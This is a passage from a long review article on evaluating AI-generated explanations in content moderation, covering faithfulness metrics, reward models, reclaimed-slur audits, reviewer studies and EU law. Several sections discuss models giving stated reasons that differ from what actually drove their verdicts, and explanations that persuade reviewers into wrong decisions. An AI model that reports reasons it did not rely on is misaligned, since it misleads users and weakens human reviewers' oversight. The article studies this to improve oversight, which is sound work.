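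Every prompt starts a new conversation, so the model has no record that the reasons are its own. The researchers compute six metrics from the answers.

| Metric | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | How confidently the model gives its reasons, and how closely they relate to the text | High |
| Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from one another | High |
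| Unused internal information | How much the model adds when asked for more from the text | Low |
| Unused external information | How much it adds when asked for outside context | Low |
| Reason sufficiency | For a toxic verdict, whether it accepts one reason as enough | High |
| Reason necessity | For a non-toxic verdict, whether it notices that a reason is missing | High |

All six depend on the model's confidence in what it wrote, which is an average of the probabilities it gave to its own tokens, weighted toward tokens that matter to the meaning. Strength of support is 80 percent confidence and 20 percent similarity to the text. A stock phrase about "harmful stereotypes" is easy to predict, so it could score well even if it explains little about the post.

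Reason sufficiency multiplies three numbers:

reason sufficiency = w × confidence × (1 − new information)

w is 1 if the model says that the one reason is enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it says more are needed. New information measures how confident and how different any extra reasons are. With Llama 8B's typical values, a confident "enough" followed by extra reasons scores about 0.61 × (1 − 0.43), or 0.35.

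#### What the models did

The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 8B, all from 2024. The table shows how often three of these models gave the answer that Mothilal and colleagues wanted, as a range across the five datasets. It uses percentages because they are easier to read than the six metrics.

| Answer | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list needs nothing more from the text | 46–62% | 89–98% | About 0% |
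| The full list needs no outside context | 34–67% | 90–95% | About 0% |
| One reason is enough (toxic verdicts) | 73–81% | 8–30% | 0% |
| A reason is missing (non-toxic verdicts) | 12–28% | 1–9% | 44–73% |

Llama 70B reaffirmed its full list of reasons in over 90 percent of cases on nearly every dataset, but it rarely rated a single reason as sufficient, whereas Llama 8B usually did. Ministral scored best at detecting missing reasons, but only because it almost always responded that more were needed, whatever the verdict.

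Some of these failures have little to do with toxicity. When shown one reason, Ministral gave an irrelevant answer more than half the time, such as repeating that the text was toxic, and the 3B Llama did so in 60 to 75 percent of cases. Llama 8B often described its full list as complete and then added to it. Mothilal and colleagues call this inconsistent, but they end their prompt by asking for "any additional reason(s) you have identified", so the extra reasons may simply be a response to that instruction.

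#### Should one reason be enough?

Mothilal and colleagues defend the one-reason rule for toxic verdicts as a precaution, because a rule that required several kinds of harm would miss texts that are harmful in only one way. They accept that each reason may describe only part of the harm.

One of their examples clearly supports this. A text denies that Muslims have a right to religious freedom, and Llama 8B's reason is that the text denies a basic human right to an entire group. When asked whether this reason was enough, the model answered no and added that the text also compares Islam with satanism and Nazism. The comparison makes the text worse, but the first reason was already enough.

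The bike post shows that a reason may not be sufficient on its own. A model might give two reasons for flagging it, that the post refers to a family from "over there" and that it tells neighbours to lock up their bikes. Neither is toxic alone, but together they make an insult. Reasons also differ in weight. If a model lists the word "damn" alongside the insinuation about theft, it should mark "damn" as insufficient. Otherwise, it would also have to flag a cyclist who complains about a damn flat tyre. Many policies also require both an attack and a protected target for hate speech, so a reason that establishes only one of these can't be sufficient.

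The first prompt makes the problem worse by asking for reasons that are jointly sufficient and not redundant. If one reason is enough to justify the verdict, the others are redundant, so a model that followed the prompt literally would list either a single reason or several that are sufficient only together. Mothilal and colleagues probably meant that the reasons shouldn't repeat each other. But Llama 70B accepted the full list and rejected its parts, as we would expect from a model that followed the prompt literally, so its low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

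The test would be fairer if people first decided which reasons were sufficient alone and researchers scored the model only on those. The necessity metric needs the same correction. "The swearing is aimed at a bicycle" may be enough to show that the cyclist's post isn't offensive, in which case a model that identifies no missing reason after researchers remove its second one isn't making a mistake.

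Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their metrics with human judgments of the explanations, but they did check that the scores move in the expected direction. When they swapped reasons between texts, for example, strength of support fell by 17 percent. Part of that fall was guaranteed, because they also halved the confidence of the swapped reasons. The metrics require token probabilities, so they can't be used with models that return only text.

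### HARM

Researchers can also train a model to grade explanations. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Vecchi and colleagues found that general-purpose reward models are poor judges of explanations of offensive posts, because they penalize the unpleasant language in explanations that spell out a stereotype. When the researchers removed references to stereotypes and bias from explanations by hand, the scores from one such model, ArmoRM, rose by 37 percent on average.

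Their alternative, HARM, learns from explanations of 30,899 posts in Social Bias Frames. Four open models, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4, Falcon 3 10B and Gemma 3 27B, each explained every post three times, producing 370,788 explanations. The first input contained only the post. The second added whether people had called it offensive, and the third also added the target group and the stereotype. Vecchi and colleagues assumed that more information would produce better explanations.

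HARM doesn't read the explanations directly. It takes 19 scores that ArmoRM gives each one, for qualities such as coherence, truthfulness and safety, and learns new weights for them. It has separate sets of weights for offensive and inoffensive posts. In training, the probability that explanation A is better than explanation B is

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to make the assumed order as probable as possible.

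The table shows how often each method gave the better-informed explanation the higher score. The last column shows how often people preferred it.

| Comparison | Language models as judges | ArmoRM | HARM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label known vs post only | 19% | 62% | 73% | 56% |
| Stereotype known vs post only | 18% | 49% | 87% | 61% |
| Stereotype known vs label known | 11% | 28% | 79% | 55% |

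The judges' figures are so far below one half that they probably include many ties, which would count as errors. ArmoRM's 28 percent is more informative. ArmoRM usually gave the lower score to the explanation written with access to the stereotype, while people slightly preferred it.

HARM corrects this, perhaps too strongly. The human figures come from 200 posts and 343 rankings, after Vecchi and colleagues discarded 257 others for poor quality. Only 23 percent of the results followed the full assumed order, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. A program that always chose the explanation based on the stereotype would score 100 percent against that order but agree with people only 55 to 61 percent of the time. HARM's score of 87 percent therefore shows that it learned the assumed order, but doesn't establish that it shares people's preferences.

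HARM may have learned partly from style. Coherence and complexity are among its most heavily weighted qualities, and the explanations based on stereotypes used harder language than the others by most readability measures. Vecchi and colleagues think complexity reflects deeper reasoning, which is possible. They could test this by rewriting the best-informed explanations in plain language and checking whether HARM still scores them as highly.

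### Which method suits which purpose

To learn whether a model objects to posts for the same reasons as its reviewers, a platform needs the reviewers to write their reasons in sentences. BERTScore can sort thousands of pairs of model and reviewer explanations so that people read the least similar ones first, but people should decide whether two explanations make the same point. The separate fields in Social Bias Frames suggest an easier way to decide, which is to check first whether both explanations name the same target and then whether they describe the same accusation.

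The quotation component of HateXScore is more useful than the total score for checking whether the words a model quotes played a part in its decision. Like any deletion test, it needs a baseline of randomly masked words, and it suits open abuse better than insinuation. The prompts from Argument-based Consistency are better for a policy with several conditions, because they can reveal whether a model would remove a post when only one condition applies. If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, a team could still use these prompts and count the answers instead of computing the six metrics.

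HARM is best suited to choosing between drafts of an explanation for users to read, once the platform has compared HARM's choices with rankings by its own staff. It can't identify which draft is faithful, because most of the explanations it was trained on came from models that were given the human verdict and wrote a justification to fit.

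## Whether models' written reasons match those people give

Readers often rate models' explanations of offensive posts highly, but there is much less evidence that models give the same reasons people would. Some studies compare people and models on categories instead of sentences. Others ask readers whether an explanation is good, and readers can like an explanation even if they would have given a different reason.

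Suppose a reviewer flags the bike post because it implies that immigrants steal, and a model writes, "The post treats newcomers as people who don't belong here." The reviewer may find the model's reason clear, relevant and true, and give it five out of five, even though it is a different objection from their own. If someone posted that newcomers should live elsewhere, without accusing them of anything, only the model's reason would apply.

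### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a useful test because the same word can be an insult or a sign of closeness. Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit covered eight systems, mostly from 2024: four general language models and four moderation systems. It used 300 posts from the IYKYK dataset, with 100 each for the n-word, a slur for gay men (the f-word) and one for women (the b-word). At least five annotators from the community concerned had judged each post, and the audit used their majority label.

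Cohen's kappa between the systems and the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the highest score was Llama 3's 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right on about 59 percent of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

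The models and the annotators weren't answering quite the same question, though. The annotators had to suppose that each post's author belonged to the group, but the models got that instruction only in their longer prompt, not in the short one. The annotators also chose between two kinds of reclamation and "neither", and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But a post that only quotes a slur could be neither reclaimed nor derogatory.

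#### What the models wrote

Only five of the eight systems gave written reasons. Two of the five, Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o, may be nearly the same model, because Chance and Chang describe them as having the same base model. Omni-Moderation normally returns scores rather than written reasons.

Different models' explanations resembled each other closely under both prompts. BERTScore averaged 0.915 with the short prompt and 0.911 when every model received the same definitions. The definitions changed much of the models' vocabulary but barely changed the score, so the score probably reflects the shared subject more than the particular reasons.

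Chance and Chang also looked for the most characteristic words in the explanations. They conclude that models have many words for what a slur does to its target but far fewer for how a community uses it. The results for the n-word support this best. When models called a use reclaimed, they wrote about "agency", "empowerment" and "communities", but "Black" wasn't among the characteristic words until the prompt told them to assume the author belonged to the group. The conclusion fits the b-word less well, because models explained its reclaimed uses with words such as "affectionately" and "playful", which describe fairly specifically what the speaker is doing.

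Word lists are a rough guide to reasons. "Positive" was the top word in several sets of explanations for *derogatory* verdicts, because models repeatedly wrote that they saw no positive intent. Some lists also come from very few explanations, such as Gemma 2's list for reclaimed uses of the n-word, which comes from three.

With the short prompt, models cited details of the post, such as emoji and hashtags, and gave different reasons for different slurs. When the prompt included definitions, their explanations of reclaimed use centred on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" for all three slurs, words that came from the prompt. Chance and Chang conclude that the reasons changed more than the decisions, but this is hard to verify because there is no common scale for comparing the two. The decisions did change, with F1 for recognising reclaimed use rising by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and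 falling for two others.

A higher F1 score didn't always mean better judgment. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a line to its policy permitting reclaimed language. But for the n-word, its estimated probability of a violation fell almost as much for derogatory uses (0.13) as for reclaimed ones (0.15), so the model had mostly become more lenient.

#### The nearest thing to a comparison of reasons

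The annotators chose category labels but didn't write reasons, so the audit can't directly show whether the models' reasons match theirs. The closest comparison comes from a question about how the slur functions in the post. Annotators and models answered it by choosing from eight categories, including quotation, sarcasm, counter-speech and discussion of identity. The table shows how often each model chose the same category as the majority of annotators.

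| Model | Short prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

The models usually did better than random guessing, which would be right about 13 percent of the time with eight categories, but they still disagreed with people on most posts. WildChat's score fell sharply because, when given definitions, the model put posts into the same three categories regardless of their content. Annotators also find this question hard and didn't always agree, so human agreement may be low too.

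Chance and Chang suggest checking whether annotators report using the same cues that models cite, such as emoji. This would compare the two sets of reasons much more directly.

### Ten attributes of hateful speech

Researchers can also ask people and models about the separate judgments that make up a verdict. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 annotators rated a total of 50,070 comments, answering ten questions about each comment they rated, such as whether it insulted, humiliated or dehumanized a group. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) sets out the spectrum these questions follow, from support for a group, through dehumanization and violence, to genocide. The separate answers would show where two people who both call a comment hateful disagree, which may be about whether it dehumanizes anyone.

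Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026), in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. All the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's on whether a comment insults, humiliates or attacks a group, but their ratings of respect, sentiment and hate speech correlated negatively with people's. If these ratings are taken literally, the models found the most contemptuous comments the most respectful, which would be strange given that they recognise insults.

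#### A possible mix-up in the scales

The direction of the rating scales is a more likely explanation. The survey's answers about insults run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the most hateful answer comes last. Its answers about respect run from "strongly disrespectful" to "strongly respectful", so the most hateful answer comes first. The corpus reverses the scores for questions like the one about respect so that a higher number always means more hateful. If researchers numbered a model's answers in the order listed and compared them with the reversed human scores, a model that agreed perfectly with people would appear inverted on those questions.

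Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put the same questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored every answer in the same direction. The last column gives the models' average kappa with the median human answer on 70 comments. This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Attribute | Most hateful answer | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Nine newer models |
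|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Last | Match people | 0.87 |
| Humiliate | Last | Match people | 0.76 |
| Attack or defend | Last | Match people | 0.82 |
| Respect | First | Inverted | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | First | Inverted | 0.90 |
| Hate speech | First | Inverted | 0.70 |

The inversion affects exactly the attributes in the table whose most hateful answer comes first. The newer models agreed with people most on respect and sentiment, two of the attributes on which the older ones seemed to fail. One of the nine newer models was Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to Llama 3.1. The nine models' average kappa on respect was 0.92, so even if the other eight had agreed perfectly with people, Llama 3.3's kappa must have been at least 0.28. Its answers on respect therefore can't have been inverted.

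This doesn't prove that a coding mistake caused the inversion, since the models and prompts may differ in other ways. The question about whether a comment calls a group inferior could help test this. Its most hateful answer also comes first, so a coding mistake should invert its ratings too. Jradi and colleagues also combined the models' ten ratings to predict each comment's overall hate score, and explained up to 71 percent of the variation. This doesn't show that the coding was correct, because their formula could use an inverted rating just as well by giving it a negative weight. Until someone checks the coding, the inversion is weak evidence that models misunderstand respect.

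#### Differences that remain

The newer models still judged comments differently from people. They were more likely to call comments hate speech, but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for killing. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65 percent of people found it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75 percent of people also thought it called for mass killing, and only one model did.

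These gaps were among the largest, so they aren't typical. Sachdeva and Boudol think that models take terms such as "dehumanize" more literally than people do, but apply the hate speech label whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. If so, a model and a person could agree that the comment about the immigrant is hateful but disagree about what is wrong with it. Reversing the order of the survey questions also made most models less likely to judge comments hateful, although the effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

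### When readers judge the explanations

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared explanations written by people and by ChatGPT. They took 795 tweets labeled as implicit hate in a dataset and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each one was hateful, and why. It classified 80 percent of them as hateful. Crowd workers then used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate the human and ChatGPT explanations for 100 tweets. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, but there was no significant difference in how informative they were.

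The human sentences were at a disadvantage because annotators had written them to record what each tweet implied, not to explain it to a reader. One tweet asks whether "identitarianism" has a better future than the "alt right" label. The annotator wrote "non-white people are enemies". ChatGPT answered three times, calling the tweet unclear once, hateful once and not hateful once. Its reason for calling it hateful was that the tweet promoted a white-centric future. Many readers would find that clearer than the annotator's statement, but it doesn't mention the people the tweet threatens, and a clarity rating doesn't measure that omission.

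Huang and colleagues also asked new raters about the tweets that ChatGPT hadn't called hateful, scoring "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as −1. The average was −0.41 for the tweet alone, −0.52 with ChatGPT's explanation and 0.29 with the human statement. They considered the human statements less convincing because 0.29 is closer to zero, but those statements moved the average by 0.70, while ChatGPT's explanations moved it by 0.11. The test statistic they report for the 0.11 shift is impossibly large for 159 tweets scored this way. It would fit a comparison with the human statements, so the shift from ChatGPT's explanations may be noise.

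#### A survey of experts

*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Italian computational linguistics conference CLiC-it, came closer to a direct comparison. The researchers gave 15 AI experts a sample of 70 texts, each with a reference explanation. An expert who accepted the reference then rated three models' explanations against it.

The experts rated only 61 percent of the references as good. This is weaker evidence against people's own reasons than it seems, because the researchers built the references from templates. For HateXplain posts, the template was "it contains the following hateful words", followed by the words people had marked.

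Reading the models' explanations lowered the experts' ratings of such explanations by an average of 48 percent for usefulness and 64 percent for trustworthiness. The experts' complaints included faulty logic, vagueness and cultural stereotypes. The models, of which Llama 2 7B is the best known, were small even for 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

BERTScore ranked the systems much as the experts did, with correlations of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.91 on the other. These correlations support using BERTScore to compare whole systems, but not to decide whether two particular sentences give the same reason.

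Eleven of the 15 experts wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and three wanted ones that fit the model's reasoning. A developer who followed the majority could make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

#### Ratings in three languages

More recent models got better ratings in *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, April 2026). The paper's system combines a language model with a vocabulary of derogatory terms. This helps with words like the Greek "αδελφή", which can mean "sister" or "nun", or be a slur for a gay man. Eighteen people from organizations working on hate speech, digital rights and online safety rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation reflected why the text was hateful. Precision is the share of the system's flags that matched the raters' majority verdict.

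| Language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: rating | Precision | Llama-based models: rating | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 0.92 | 3.92 | 0.82 |
| French | 4.45 | 0.96 | 4.40 | 0.92 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 0.75 | 3.19 | 0.82 |

Liartis and colleagues suggest that Greek explanations scored lower partly because the system wrongly flagged more Greek texts. A rater who thinks a text is harmless will dislike any explanation of why it is hateful. This may explain the lower scores for Claude, but the Llama-based models had the same precision in both languages, and their rating still fell from 3.92 in English to 3.19 in Greek. Poorer explanations in Greek, or stricter raters, probably account for some of the difference.

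Raters most often complained that explanations contained irrelevant information or were too long. Some also wrote that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. This complaint is more revealing than the average rating, because someone can agree that a text is hateful and still reject the model's account of how bad it is. The raters didn't write their own explanations, so we can't tell how often they would have given the same reasons, or how they would have rated an explanation written by a person.

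### Which human reasons to look for

Research on why people take offence can help researchers decide which differences between reasons matter. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language comments and fill in a questionnaire about their moral values. Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. The values of care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual degradation) helped account for these differences.

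Suppose two people flag a crude sexual joke about nuns. One thinks it would hurt nuns, and the other thinks it is filthy. Only the second person is likely to object to an equally crude joke about nobody in particular. A test that recorded only the target and the accusation would miss this difference, so tests should also record the moral ground for the objection. However, participants in the study rated comments without explaining their ratings, so the results show which values are associated with taking offence, but not which reasons people would write down.

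Nationality is a poor substitute for asking individuals. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, compared with 2.9 percent to country and 0.7 percent to region. A model that gives what it takes to be the typical Brazilian reason could therefore be wrong about most Brazilians. In the ten-attribute study, Jradi and colleagues found that telling models to answer as members of a demographic group made them less confident but didn't bring their answers closer to people's.

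The speaker can matter as much as the words. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws on interviews with seven researchers who had studied or experienced online hate. The factors they used to judge hate speech included the speaker, the target, the content and the effect. Whether a slur is being reclaimed often depends on who is speaking, and a model may have to guess that from the post.

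People can agree fairly well on such categories. For a Persian benchmark, *From Triage to Impact* (2026), annotators chose the moral values at stake in each text and marked the shortest words that supported their choice. Their agreement on the values had an F1 of 0.77 overall, or 0.61 when rare values counted as much as common ones. The words they marked overlapped with an IoU of 0.76, compared with about 0.35 for HateXplain, probably in part because they were told to mark as little as possible.

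A direct test could use the same kind of categories to compare people's reasons with a model's. Reviewers would write their reasons before seeing the model's, and other people would code both sets for target, accusation, moral ground and the speaker's role, without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers would then rate the model's explanations separately, which would show how often they liked one that gave a different reason from their own. The posts should include harmless ones, such as friendly uses of slurs, because a model can give the same reasons as people for why a post is hateful and still fail to explain why a similar one isn't.

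## Deciding how far to trust automated moderation

A platform can let a moderation model act alone on some kinds of post, send other kinds to a person, and decide separately whether users should see the model's explanations.

The table below suggests what to do with each combination of results. It applies to kinds of post, such as open insults or insinuations about immigrants, rather than to single posts, for which faithfulness tests are too noisy to rely on. "Agree" means the model matches reviewers about as well as they match one another.

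| Labels | Reasons | Faithful? | Likely situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Yes | The model flags these posts on the reviewers' grounds | Accept its verdicts and keep checking a sample |
| Agree | Agree | No | The model repeats the reviewers' reason but relies on something else | Withhold the explanation and send unusual posts to a person |
| Agree | Differ | Yes | The model relies on different evidence | Accept if the policy recognizes that evidence, otherwise send to a person |
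| Agree | Differ | No | Nobody knows why the labels match | Withhold the explanation and send to a person until tests show what the model relies on |
| Differ | Agree | Yes | Both see the same evidence but draw the line in different places | Revise the policy text |
| Differ | Differ | Yes | One side missed something or used the wrong evidence | Re-examine the human label, and revise the policy text if the label was right |
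| Differ | Either | No | The explanation gives no help in settling the disagreement | Withhold the explanation and send to a person |

The second row is the easiest to mistake for success. Its matching labels are good evidence about posts like those in the sample, but weaker evidence about next year's posts, which may express the same insinuations in different words.

The fifth row could describe the post about the new family and the bikes. The reviewer's and the model's rationales might both be that the post implies immigrants steal, but the reviewer removes it and the model leaves it up because the policy bans only "direct attacks". The platform has to decide whether an insinuation is a direct attack and write the answer down, because more training won't settle that question.

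How closely a model's reasons need to match people's depends on what the platform does with the model's verdict. Suspending someone's account calls for stronger evidence than placing a post behind a warning.

### A small audit with invented figures

Suppose a news site wants its model to hide offensive comments before anyone checks them. All the figures in this example are invented. The site samples 400 comments: 150 with insults aimed at someone, 150 that users reported although they contain no abusive word, and 100 with harmless swearing, like the cyclist's complaint about a damn flat tire. The audit has four steps:

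1. Two reviewers separately label each comment and write a reason for anything they flag. The site counts a comment as offensive if both flag it.
2. The model gives each comment a label and then a reason.
3. An editor, who doesn't know who wrote which reason, decides whether pairs of reasons name the same target and the same accusation.
4. For comments that the model and both reviewers flagged, the editor rewrites the part that the model's reason refers to. As a control, the editor also makes a separate version with an equally long change elsewhere. The model then labels both versions.

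| | Open abuse | Possible insinuation | Harmless swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewers flag | 130 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the model flags | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Only the reviewers flag | 5 | 23 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 11 | 37 | 72 |
| Model gives the same reason as a reviewer | 85% | 45% | – |
| Two reviewers give the same reason | 88% | 70% | – |
| Verdict changes without the stated evidence | 80% | 35% | – |
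| Verdict changes after the control edit | 8% | 30% | – |

Labels match on 330 of the 400 comments, or 82.5 percent, but the site can't decide what to do from that average. The model does well by every measure on open abuse, so the first row of the decision table applies there.

For comments that rely on insinuation, removing the evidence the model cites changes its verdict only 5 percentage points more often than the control edit does. With 80 comments, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the test gives no good evidence that the explanations are faithful. The site should send these comments to a person without the model's explanation. Before seeing the model's reasons, the editor also rereads the ten comments that only the model flagged. The reviewers had missed a coded phrase in four of them, so the site corrects those labels.

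The model's mistakes on harmless swearing are easier to fix. In 25 of the 28 cases, the model gives the swear word as its reason, and removing the word reverses the verdict. Because the explanation is faithful, the site uses it to correct the policy, adding a sentence that says swearing breaks the rules only when it is aimed at a person or group.

Nobody will sort live comments into these three kinds by hand. A word list can separate comments with abusive or swear words from the rest, but it would group open abuse with harmless swearing. Under the old policy, the model flagged 162 comments in those two groups and was wrong about 32 of them (20 percent).

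The site therefore tests the new policy on 250 fresh comments, again 150 with open abuse and 100 with harmless swearing. The model flags 138 comments, 9 of them (6.5 percent) wrongly. The site decides to hide flagged comments automatically if they contain a listed word, with the option to appeal to a person. People will review all reported comments without a listed word. Before launch, the site should reweight the 6.5 percent to match its real traffic, because the error rate will be higher if harmless swearing is more common there than in the sample.

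### How explanations change readers' decisions

Sending a post to a human reviewer is a safeguard only if the reviewer can disagree with the model, and the model's explanation can make disagreeing harder.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (IJCAI 2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets from HateXplain was hateful and, separately, why it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States through crowd platforms. Three people rated each combination of tweet and explanation from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and others rated the tweets alone.

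Tweets that most of the original annotators had called normal had an average rating of 3.16 when people saw no explanation. The average rose to 3.64 when people read an explanation of why the tweets were hateful, and fell to 2.73 when they read an explanation of why they weren't. For tweets that most annotators had called hateful, reading an explanation of why they weren't lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. GPT-3 had been told which side to argue, so its explanations were persuasive whether or not they were right.

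Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who saw none. Some verdicts would have differed even without explanations, especially since the original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets. A second group without explanations would have shown how many. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion.

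#### Reasoning traces and false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested whether a reasoning model's written thinking, called its trace, and other kinds of explanation help people spot wrong answers. High school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems, four of them right and four wrong. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

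| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but the table only partly supports this. Both raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points. The one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points, and the traces did not raise it at all. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest,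 at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation.

A moderator's feeling of having understood a model is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 produced answers, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote arguments for them. Readers said that 83 percent of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, but they said so of only 56.5 percent of R1's own reasoning traces.

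*Understanding How Large Language Model Reasoning Traces Influence Performance and Metacognition* (Fernandes, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 559 people and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Participants solved ten logic problems like those in law school admission tests. Showing them a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer raised their trust but didn't improve their performance.

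#### Arguments on both sides

The study closest to moderation among these suggests that showing people arguments for and against an answer can protect them from a model's mistakes. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Participants had to choose which provision of criminal law each post broke. One group got a single suggested provision with a reason, another got arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no help. Each person in the two groups with help saw two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with deliberately wrong help.

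| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the help was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choice when the help was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the help was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

If these figures held elsewhere, showing both sides would lead to more correct choices unless the AI was right more than about 86 percent of the time. The advantage was smaller when the wrong suggestion was plainly irrelevant, presumably because people could tell it was wrong anyway. Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons participants wrote in their reports.

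Moderators may not take the time to read explanations that give both sides. In the GPT-3 study, two-sided explanations with step-by-step reasoning changed fewer verdicts than the other kinds, but they averaged 173 words. Sixty-nine of the 300 people who rated tweets with them never scrolled to the end.

#### When explanations help

Short explanations tied to particular words can make experienced moderators faster. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

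The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, with no significant change in accuracy. That would be about 35 minutes in eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing. The general rule text saved no time, and only 8 percent of moderators said they consistently took it into account. The tags made 36 percent of moderators significantly faster and 12 percent significantly slower. All the slower ones had started the experiment with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

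These moderators seem harder to mislead than the crowd workers in the GPT-3 study. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation of why it supposedly did, and the moderators' accuracy on harmless posts didn't fall significantly. Another tenth broke the policy but had the wrong explanation, which is a weaker test because a moderator who believed the explanation would still have reached the right verdict.

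The main limitation is that the explanations came from a human-annotated dataset. Calabrese and colleagues avoided model-generated explanations because the best available model had an F1 of only about 53 percent. Their result therefore measures how much time good explanations could save, and a platform would have to repeat the test with its own model's explanations.

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) used tags made by a small model trained on GPT-4o's output. Its 100 crowd workers classified 79 percent of posts correctly when the tags marked the post's intent, such as a threat, compared with 67 percent with no highlights, 66 percent with randomly placed intent tags, and 68 percent with the mentioned group highlighted. The intent tags also slowed these less experienced readers by about six seconds per post.

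The tags may have produced part of the gain by revealing the answer, since a tag such as "threat" is close to a verdict. The researchers also kept only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed, which removed the most disputed posts. A platform can test its own reviewers more strictly by planting some wrong explanations and counting how many they reject. Reviewers should also record their own verdict on at least a sample of posts before they see the model's.

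### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give users clear and specific reasons when they restrict content because they consider it illegal or against their terms. The duty applies when a service removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account.

The statement has to identify the restriction, the facts and circumstances the service relied on, and any use of automated means in the decision. It must also name the law or contract term, explain why the content falls under it, and describe how the user can challenge the decision. The information should be precise enough for the user to do so effectively.

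A plausible but unfaithful explanation could meet part of this requirement. If a model removes the bike post because of the word "damn", a statement that the post demeans immigrants may still correctly explain which rule the post breaks. But the statement must also give the facts that the service relied on. Taken literally, a claim that the service relied on the insinuation would be false if its software reacted only to the swear word.

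A platform could answer that the service, not the model, makes the decision, and that the service relies on whatever ground it adopts. This is convincing when a person has read the post and agreed with the stated reason, but much less so when software removes the post and generates the statement without anyone reading either.

Users would rarely be able to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, because Article 17 doesn't require services to test explanations for faithfulness. An unfaithful statement can still harm an appeal. Someone who removes the insinuation from the bike post but keeps "damn" may have it blocked again.

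### A system that returns reasons

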